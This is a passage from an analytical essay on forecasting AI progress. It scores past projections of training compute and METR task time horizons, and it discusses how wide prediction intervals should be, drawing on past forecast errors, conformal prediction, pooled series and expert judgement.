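Only xAI's models fell far outside the forecast. Epoch AI's estimates for other leading models of early 2025 are 1.5 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, just above the original limit, and 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, inside the interval. Both estimates are rough. Epoch AI calls the first speculative, and it inferred the second from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Grok-3, it had information about the hardware and training time. A projection for the largest model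 depends on whichever company spends the most, and Sevilla and colleagues had warned that outliers tend to dominate trends in record-setting models.

By September 2026 the forecast no longer missed. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but the central projection had risen to about 10^26.8, slightly above Grok 4's compute. Grok 4 was also within the forecast interval of 10^25.8 to 10^27.3. Both the projection and the interval are interpolated between 2025 and 2030. Companies don't publish compute figures for many of their models, so the true record may well be higher.

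### What the miss shows

Grok-3 was about 0.7 orders of magnitude above the central path, nearly three times the distance from the centre to the upper limit. If the interval was meant to contain about 95% of outcomes, bad luck is a poor explanation for an error that large, and the missing shocks are a better one.

The miss is much weaker evidence that the trend has accelerated. Training compute grew 7.2-fold a year from the largest model at the start of 2022 to Grok-3, but only 4.8-fold a year when measured from GPT-3 in May 2020, which is in line with the usual estimates. The first rate is higher because the largest models had fallen behind the trend by early 2022, and the projection started from that low point.

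Epoch AI's 2024 update provides a second test. It recommended a growth rate of 4- to 5-fold a year and showed that applying this rate to GPT-3 came close to the training compute of two large models from 2023. The data behind the growth rate included both models, so this was not a real forecast. But extending the same calculation to February 2025 gives 2.0 to 5.8 × 10^26 operations, a range that contains the training compute of Grok-3, which did not exist when the update was published.

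A forecaster in June 2020 would have been less sure of the growth rate. Using data only up to that date, Epoch AI finds growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives between 7 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^27 operations by February 2025. This range is about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale as the 2022 interval for 2025, and Grok-3 falls well within it. The difference between two reasonable ways of measuring the trend indicated the uncertainty better than resampling within one of them did.

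We can't yet score the reversion date, the input that matters most in later years. The 2030 interval for the largest model can no longer turn out too high, because Grok 4 practically reached the interval's lower limit of 10^26.71 in 2025.

### Compute per run and compute sold

The most recent change of pace is in a different series, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, estimates that this has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when sales surged after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI also finds signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet entered the sales figures.

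The table compares this with other current estimates, mostly from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of figures updated in November 2026. The rate for the largest data centre comes from a separate Epoch AI estimate.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
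| Capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Compute sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold | 1.7 years |

Compute sold is a different measure from compute per training run, and someone who confused them would conclude that the training trend had broken in 2024. The two can grow at different rates for a while, because a developer can train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. But if training runs grow fivefold a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that supply doubles every year unless runs get longer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research and services to customers as well as training. If a company started with an eighth of the total and its share doubled every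 year, the company would need the entire supply within three years. A single run uses only part of a company's compute, so runs could keep growing faster than the supply for somewhat longer.

Developers may also choose not to increase the compute used in their largest training runs. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT models, and at that rate GPT-5 would have used around 2 × 10^27 operations. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got better returns from post-training, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as step-by-step reasoning. The largest models are also no longer certain to be the best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than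 smaller models such as GPT-5.

Training compute, the quantity in the 2022 projection, is becoming harder to define. If a developer trains a small model on text produced by a larger one, it is unclear whether the compute used to train the larger model should count towards the total.

### Money, power and chips

Compute per training run grows about fivefold a year, because spending grows 3.5-fold and performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold. Most of the growth therefore comes from larger budgets. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the largest run of 2030 would cost about $260 billion.

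Some of the largest buyers are already near the limit of what they can pay for out of income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, raise capital or draw on savings. AI developers' budgets were still growing fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

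If spending on the largest runs stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which doubles every 1.7 years. That is almost the same as the 20-month doubling time that the 2022 projection reverts to. At that pace, the cost of computation falls tenfold in just under six years, between the 7 years of the middle scenario and the 4 years of the most optimistic one. By Epoch AI's reasoning, the fast trend could then last longer than the 8 years that got 75% of the weight. But the evidence covers less than four years, with almost no gains until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as a new generation of chips replaced the previous one.

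Power and construction limit growth more predictably. *Trends in AI* estimates that today's largest data centres have a capacity of close to a gigawatt and that one of that size takes about two years to build. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculates that if past trends continue, the leading system of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, two million chips and $200 billion of hardware. Because construction takes so long, building plans provide information about the next two years that the trend can't. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the record doubled every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by then, so it will grow more slowly than that unless another site overtakes Hyperion.

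According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for March 2026, the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, rather than the processors themselves. Supply can still rise quickly. Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed AI chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

The length of training runs may be the first limit to slow the growth in training compute. Longer runs have provided about a third of that growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that it could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Losing a third of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would reduce the rate from fivefold to 2.9-fold a year.

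The table extends Grok 4's compute from July 2025 to the start of 2030 at several of these rates.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2020 continues | 5-fold | 10^29.8 |
| Runs stop getting longer | 2.9-fold | 10^28.8 |
| Runs grow as fast as chip sales | 2.5-fold | 10^28.5 |
| Spending per run stays constant | 1.5-fold | 10^27.5 |

The 2022 interval for 2030, from 10^26.71 to 10^29.47, contains every outcome except continued fivefold growth. It is that wide because it includes uncertainty about the reversion date, which had much less effect on the 2025 interval. But the bottom third now looks unlikely. Colossus 2 could already train a model with about 10^27.7 operations by running at 40% of its theoretical speed for 100 days, so a lower figure in 2030 would mean that no developer had used a site of that size for even one such run.

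## How far can trends in AI capabilities be extended?

AI capabilities have no natural unit like the arithmetic operation for training compute, so researchers must build a scale before they can extend a trend. A change to the scale can then look like a change in the trend. Two such scales are METR's task time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which follows Ho and colleagues in combining scores from many benchmarks. Both have short records, and both seem to show a break in trend in 2024.

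### How METR estimates a task time horizon

METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. To find a task's length, METR times skilled people and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length instead. Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

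chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's task time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a task time horizon of 12 hours, but an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 70 minutes.

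Many of the tasks are similar, so METR groups them into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR computes the 95% interval with a bootstrap, which draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729.

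That interval shows how much the result might have changed with a different selection of similar tasks. It doesn't account for errors in the human times, a differently shaped curve, or a change in the trend. One of the main METR researchers behind the measure had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The shape of the curve matters most for the strongest models, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its task time horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12. Better performance on short tasks lowers the estimate because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers the estimate to about 7 hours. Errors in the task lengths probably inflate it too, since the tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose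 lengths were overestimated. A rough correction lowers the estimate by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size.

Most of these errors affect the level of the trend more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could still shift the task time horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would move a forecast date by about five months for a trend that doubles every 131 days. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to faster workers, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

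### Three doubling times from one record

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the task time horizon against release date, using models that set a record. The slope depends on the first year included. *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced some tasks and added others, so it gives results for both the old and new task sets.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time from 320 minutes to 167 hours |
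|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.2 years |

The last column uses the new tasks and a target of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is 31 times the task time horizon of Opus 4.5, or almost exactly five doublings. If we count from that model's release, AI would reach month-long tasks in July 2028, September 2027 or February 2027.

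Changing the trend's starting year moves the forecast date by a year and a half, more than the statistical error does. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts the target 1.5 to 2.2 years away. The interval for Opus 4.5's starting level spans about two doublings, or nine months at 131 days each.

These three doubling times cover overlapping periods that all include the latest models, so they do not describe three separate eras. A single speed-up in growth, a gradual one, or a few unusually strong recent models could each produce this pattern. Forecasters already faced this problem in August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. They had to decide whether less than eight months of faster growth was the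 start of a new era.

Progress since 2023 looks about 20% faster on the new tasks, although most of the AI models behind the two trends are the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers little reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and the two sets mostly overlap.

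### One break in 2024, with several dates

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's task time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One consisted of two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models.

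To test how well each curve predicted new data, Epoch AI fitted it to the early part of a record, measured its errors over the next six months, added one observation and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, progress had accelerated and the separate lines for reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

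The test is a good guide to which curve to use for the next six months. It can't show which one will hold for ten years, because curves that differ widely over a decade may hardly differ over half a year. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 did not know that reasoning models were coming and so could not have fitted a separate line to them.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and AI companies have not trained them for these conditions. But only about a year of the data comes from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss a break in the trend.

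The proposed dates for the break differ by several months. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure became 40% faster in October 2024. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, came out between those dates, in September. They could still be the cause of the break, because the April date may result from the method Epoch AI used, which fits two lines that have to meet. When Epoch AI later fitted two separate lines, the reasoning trend began almost 5 points above the other one. Lines that have to meet cannot show such a jump, so they bend earlier. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it crosses the other one in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out.

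Part of the acceleration in METR's time horizons may come from measuring progress by task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. But growth stayed fast afterwards, with the time horizon doubling about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, to Opus 4.5 nine months later.

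### What the break did to a prediction interval

The ECI shows how badly a prediction interval can fail when a trend breaks. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction interval around each trend line. In mid-December 2024, the upper limit for the non-reasoning trend was 139.2 points, but OpenAI's o1, released that week, scored 142.7. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, while the non-reasoning trend extended to that date gives about 144.

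For the reasoning line, the 90% interval for the start of 2027 is 166 to 176 points. Epoch AI recalculates the index 500 times from resampled data, fits a line each time, and adds the scatter of models around it. The interval therefore covers errors in the scores and the next model's chance deviation from the line. It does not cover a new break in the trend or the error in the slope that the scatter causes. With only 13 record-setting models, including the slope error would make the scatter's contribution about a quarter larger by January 2027. It would matter much more in a forecast for 2030.

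### Curves that agree only about the past

For dates further ahead, the shape of the curve matters more than the scatter around it. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves to METR's results on individual tasks. One was a straight line on the logarithmic scale, two (a quadratic and a power law) allowed growth to accelerate, and the fourth was an S-shaped curve that eventually levelled off. Moss estimated the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every task together, so that two tasks of the same length could differ in difficulty.

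All four curves fitted the data about equally well. The table shows Moss's 95% intervals for when AI models will succeed half the time at tasks of two lengths. The longer length, 125 years, is a threshold associated with automated coding in the AI Futures forecasting model.

| Curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
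| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The average dates from the straight line and the quadratic are 10 months apart for one-month tasks and 31 months apart for 125-year tasks. A forecaster who gives those two curves equal weight needs an interval nearly five years wide for the longer tasks, about twice as wide as the interval from the straight line alone. The S-shaped curve almost never reaches either length, so adding it would leave a sizeable chance that AI never reaches the longer one.

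Moss's main data cover only a short period, from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the straight line fitted to them reaches 125-year tasks in about mid-2032. The forecast horizon is therefore about 2.4 times the length of the record (h/T ≈ 2.4), far beyond any ratio Lunsford and West tested. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the prior for that date. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the times humans take to complete the tasks as exact.

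METR researchers replied in the comments, and one noted that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019. He or she guessed that only a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record well. Moss added the older models and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, though the longer record has a visible bend that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. Both may be partly right, since a longer record can be evidence against some curves without showing which of the others will hold.

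The replies gave stronger reasons to doubt Moss's second claim, that METR overstates 80% task time horizons about tenfold. Moss had argued that METR's figure applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, but a randomly chosen task may be much harder. The METR researchers answered that they fit their curve to every task of a given length, so it already accounts for the hard ones. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's figure was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to Moss's and got 80% figures about twice as high as METR's, whereas Moss's were about a tenth of METR's. Moss's figures are probably lower because Moss's measure of spread includes errors in METR's estimates of some task lengths. This dispute affects forecast dates by a year or two, less than the choice of curve does.

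Other forecasts are just as sensitive to the assumed shape of the trend. The researcher at METR thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite task time horizon. But there is little data on how quickly doublings get easier, and changing only that parameter in the AI Futures model moves the forecast arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

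### Scoring a forecast for 2026

An early test is Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest task time horizon at the end of that year, which had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but the median was higher because growth might have sped up.

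On METR's old tasks, Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 289 minutes. By the end of 2026, that would grow to about 20 hours at the rate since 2019, 26 hours at the rate since 2023, and 62 hours at the rate since 2024. Cotra's range includes the first two figures but not the third, so she gave less than a 20% chance that growth would continue at the rate since 2024.

Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra had joined METR and thought the January forecast was much too conservative. Cotra now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if they could still be measured.

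In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported task time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. On these numbers, the outcome is close to the median of the January forecast, and the March guess looks nearly four times too high.

But METR had changed the tasks again. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from February, the record would have been about 74 hours by the date of the report and would reach 96 hours by the end of December. On that scale, the January forecast was too low and the March guess was about right.

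The gap between 27 and 74 hours could mean that the old tasks overstated Opus 4.6's abilities, as METR's corrections for noise suggest, or that the new tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length. Growth since February may also have been slower than the overall trend. We can't separate these explanations without results for the same models on both sets of tasks. The January forecast was therefore correct only on the new scale, and one correct forecast is weak evidence of good calibration.

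### A second break?

The present era may already have ended. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

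Public ECI scores partly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. But no Anthropic model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, and measuring up to that date lowers the ratio to 1.4. Fable 5 was also only half a point above the straight-line trend for reasoning models from all companies. A doubling in the pace of progress might not show up clearly in so few records.

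### Do the measures corroborate each other?

The ECI, METR's measure and the mathematics index all accelerated in 2024. This agreement helps rule out some errors more than others. The mathematics index does not use METR's figures for how long tasks take people, so a mistake in those figures could not have caused the index to accelerate. The agreement is therefore useful evidence that something changed in the AI models themselves.

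The measures share other sources of error. They test many of the same models from the same few companies, so one unusually strong release raises all of them. The three that accelerated also focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI points out that this makes those subjects natural targets for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Test designers may add another shared bias. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, and says most benchmark developers do the same.

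If m measures have equally variable errors, and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average is as precise as

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent measures. With r at 0.8, four measures are worth about 1.2. Nobody has estimated r for these four, but it would have to be below about 0.33 for them to be worth even two. Costa's count of AI forecasting evidence, which treated METR's 52 results as coming from one source, led to a similarly low figure.

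Three measures that agree on the same break still record only one break, so their agreement doesn't add to the number of eras or give a forecaster more past growth rates to draw on. A future change in how companies train models would probably affect all three measures together.

The common trend also may not extend to other kinds of work. METR found task time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extending a forecast from checkable software tasks to research as a whole therefore requires a separate argument.

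### How many years ahead?

Task length becomes a doubtful unit of measurement when tasks are very long. Cotra argues that an hour of debugging is hard to split among colleagues, but a project lasting months or years nearly always divides into smaller pieces. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then manage much longer projects by dividing them up, and its measured task time horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this will work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. METR's original tasks are also self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. It is therefore unclear what a 125-year task would be, or how anyone would test an AI on one.

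Suppose, though, that the measure keeps its meaning and doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026. It would reach 167 hours in about nine and a half months, and 125 working years of 2,000 hours each in about four years. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives the chance that the trend breaks before it reaches each length. METR's record covers about 7.8 years and contains one or two breaks, depending on whether growth sped up again after October 2025.

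| Breaks in the record | Prior | Chance of a break before month-long tasks | Chance of a break before 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Scale-free | 9% | 34% |
| One | Uniform | 18% | 56% |
| Two | Scale-free | 18% | 56% |
| Two | Uniform | 25% | 71% |

Extending the present trend to month-long tasks is therefore reasonable, though there is perhaps a one-in-five chance that the trend breaks first. For 125-year tasks, the chance of a break is about even. A break could make AI reach these tasks earlier or later than the trend predicts, since the 2024 break made growth faster, but a shortage of compute or money would make it slower.

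## How can a forecaster justify the width of an interval?

The width of a long-range interval depends on persistence, future breaks and growth after a break. A short record contains little evidence about any of these. A forecaster can look for more evidence in the errors of earlier forecasts, the histories of similar series, limits on growth and expert judgement, but each of these sources requires its own assumption.

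### Past forecast errors

Textbook formulas estimate future errors from how closely a model fits past data. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* tested this approach on 1,001 series. About the expected share of observations fell outside the intervals during model fitting, but far more did in real forecasts.

We can instead measure the forecast errors. Gardner (1988) describes a procedure published by Williams and Goodman in 1971. The forecaster fits a model to the first part of a series, makes forecasts, records how far the outcomes differ from them, then adds the next observation to the data and repeats the process. If 90% of past ten-year outcomes were between 2 units below the forecast and 1.5 above it, the 90% interval for a new ten-year forecast also runs from 2 units below it to 1.5 above. The work was so tedious that Gardner knew of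 no applications in the 17 years after 1971, but a computer can now do it in seconds.

A forecaster can base an interval's width on past forecast errors, which reflect everything that went wrong, including bad models and breaks in the trend. Lee and Scholtes (2013) prove in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* that such intervals have the right coverage on average in a long enough record, even if the forecasting model is wrong. The proof assumes that the process behind the data doesn't change over time and that every forecast uses the same number of past observations. If that number grows over time, the early errors come from shorter samples and overstate the error in the latest estimate.

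In simulations with 120 observations, Lee and Scholtes gave one model a constant bias. Its 80% intervals contained 59% of outcomes one step ahead when calculated with the usual formula, but 79% when based on past errors. Using past errors helped less when the data followed a random walk and the model wrongly assumed a return to the average. In that case, it raised the share of outcomes inside the intervals ten steps ahead from 67% to 73%.

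Lee and Scholtes consider the method fairly robust up to ten steps ahead if the record has more than 120 observations, which for yearly data means more than 120 years. If each forecast uses 30 years of data, a 120-year record gives 81 ten-year errors, but these cover only nine separate decades. The imaginary series has 12 yearly changes, so it would give one ten-year error, from a forecast based on two changes.

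A forecaster can take past errors directly from official forecasts instead of reconstructing them. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) studied the US Energy Information Administration's yearly forecasts of 18 quantities, such as gas prices and electricity sales. They estimated the size of the errors from forecasts up to 2002 and tested the resulting intervals on later forecasts. A normal distribution with the same spread as past errors worked best for 9 of the 18 quantities and second best for another 5. The Administration's range of scenarios contained only 14% of outcomes, although the agency had never attached a probability to that range.

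The size of past errors was more useful than their direction. Correcting for past bias made the forecasts worse for most quantities. Kaack and colleagues also warn that the errors probably don't come from a stable process, since technology, regulation and the Administration's models all change. They had about 30 years of forecasts and tested them up to 12 years ahead, so the test includes few separate periods.

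### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a guaranteed coverage. It assumes that the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, so the next error is equally likely to have any rank in size among them. With 19 past errors, there is an 18 in 20 chance that the next one is no larger than the 18th smallest. Adding and subtracting that amount from the new forecast therefore gives a 90% interval. In general, with n past errors, the forecaster uses the one with rank

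0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up

The guarantee rests on the same ranking argument that gave a fourth era a 50% chance of falling between the fastest and slowest of the first three, so it doesn't require a normal distribution or a correct model.

With nine past errors, the largest one sets the 90% interval. With fewer than nine, the rank required by the formula exceeds the number of errors, so no finite interval has the guarantee. Three past errors support an interval of at most 75%. Nine errors from non-overlapping ten-year forecasts require 90 years of outcomes, plus the years of data needed to make the first forecast. Overlapping forecasts supply more errors, but the simple guarantee no longer holds because neighbouring errors resemble each other.

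A break also destroys exchangeability, since errors from a calm era are little help in predicting errors in the next era. The guarantee holds only on average over many forecasts, so coverage could be 97% in ordinary years and 40% just after a break. Some newer versions drop the assumption of exchangeability and instead widen the interval after each miss and narrow it after each success. This works well for daily forecasts, but with ten-year forecasts, the first correction would come only after ten years.

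### Pooling many series

If one record is too short, a forecaster can combine it with others. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) combines records of GDP per head from 113 countries, covering up to 118 years. In the model, each country's income follows a common trend plus its own departure from it, which fades over a century or more. Data from all the countries help to estimate how large and persistent those departures are.

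Pooling usually narrowed the intervals and removed some absurd forecasts. Fitted to South Korea's record alone, the same model predicts that Korean income per head will be more than six times the US level in 100 years. The pooled model allows for the tendency of rich countries to grow more slowly, which Korea's own record barely shows. Even with pooling, the 67% interval for US growth over the next century is 0.7% to 2.6% a year, so incomes would double at the lower limit and rise thirteenfold at the upper limit.

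The intervals stay wide because the countries share so much. Changes in income over 50 years have an average correlation of 0.59 between pairs of countries. By the formula used earlier for correlated AI measures, 113 countries with that correlation are worth

113 / (1 + 112 × 0.59) ≈ 1.7

independent ones for estimating an average 50-year change. Without the common trend, the correlation falls to 0.08, and the countries are worth about 11. Pooling is therefore much better at showing how countries differ from the world trend than at showing where that trend will go.

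Data from 113 countries provide almost no information about how much the common growth rate drifts, so Müller and colleagues had to rely on a prior. With their preferred prior, the 67% interval for the common trend over 100 years is 0.9% to 2.7% a year. Halving the assumed drift narrows it to 1.3% to 2.6%, and raising the drift by half widens it to 0.5% to 2.9%. The widest interval is 1.8 times as wide as the narrowest.

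Müller and colleagues also tested forecasts of each country's position relative to the common trend. For forecasts made in 1987 and 1997, the outcomes were spread about as expected. For 20-year forecasts made in 1977, 57% of countries ended up in the bottom quarter of their forecast distributions, compared with the expected 25%. Even with the model's allowance for some shared movement within groups of countries, a mismatch that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

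Pooling also assumes that the series belong together. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2013) notes that countries' growth has averaged 2% a year with a standard deviation of 2%. Another two decades of 9% growth in China would be 3.5 standard deviations above average, which the paper calls an extraordinary tail event. That is a strong reason to expect a slowdown if China is a typical draw from this distribution, but a weaker one if its growth has unusual causes.

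Farmer and Lafond's pooled estimate of autocorrelation is a good guide for a new technology only if that technology's costs behave like those in their sample.

### Physical and financial limits

A limit can rule out outcomes that a statistical formula allows. Student's t distribution, applied to the three doubling times of AI training compute, gives some chance that the next era's doubling time will be only hours. No factory could supply chips at that rate, so a forecaster can rule it out without a long record.

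Limits usually narrow only one end of an interval. Shortages of money, power or chips restrict how fast growth can be, but they don't show how slow it might be. Existing equipment can narrow the lower end. As we saw, one data centre already under way makes the bottom third of Epoch AI's interval for training compute in 2030 unlikely.

A budget is a weaker limit than a law of physics because people can decide to raise it. A technical limit may disappear if someone finds a substitute for the scarce input. The forecaster should therefore give the limit its own interval instead of treating it as fixed. Epoch AI did this for the date when spending could no longer keep up with the compute trend.

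### Expert judgement

Experts can take account of changes that have not yet appeared in the data, such as a new policy or production method, but *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions* cites evidence that they tend to underestimate uncertainty, particularly when recent trends have been stable. Overconfidence is a particular problem then, because a long stable period may contain no example of the break that the interval needs to allow for. Experts' ranges also did worse than simple statistical ones in the comparison of energy costs by Meng and colleagues.

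The economists Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus compared expert and statistical forecasts of world growth. According to *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), a University of Illinois press release, they estimated that output per head would grow by 2.03% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Both approaches implied much more uncertainty than climate studies had assumed. One standard deviation either side of that estimate gives a range of 0.9% to 3.1% a year, so incomes in 2100 would be between 2.3 and 16 times their 2010 level.

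Müller and colleagues' model gives a very similar 67% interval for the world over 100 years, 1.1% to 3.0%. This agreement is reassuring, but the two intervals are not independent, because the survey gave the experts a chart of growth rates from 1900 to 2000 (Christensen, 2015, *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth*) and the model uses much the same history.

The experts also disagreed about how uncertain they should be. In Christensen's interim results from 11 experts, the standard deviations ranged from 0.17 to 2.16 percentage points and the central forecasts from 0.6% to 4.3% a year. Christensen averaged the experts' answers at each percentile, which gave a combined standard deviation of 1.15. This leaves out most of the disagreement between their central forecasts. If we instead assume that any one of the 11 could be right, the variances add:

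combined variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of their central forecasts

This gives 1.75 + 0.72, or a standard deviation of 1.57, which is more than a third wider.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used both ways of combining forecasts. They asked economists how fast the US economy would grow from 2025 to 2029 if AI progress was rapid. The medians of the economists' 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.2% and 5.5% a year. Averaging their whole distributions raised the upper figure to 6.4%. Karger and colleagues prefer the medians and cite evidence that this method may be more accurate. A forecaster who uses medians should still report the other result, because readers can't otherwise see how much the experts disagree.

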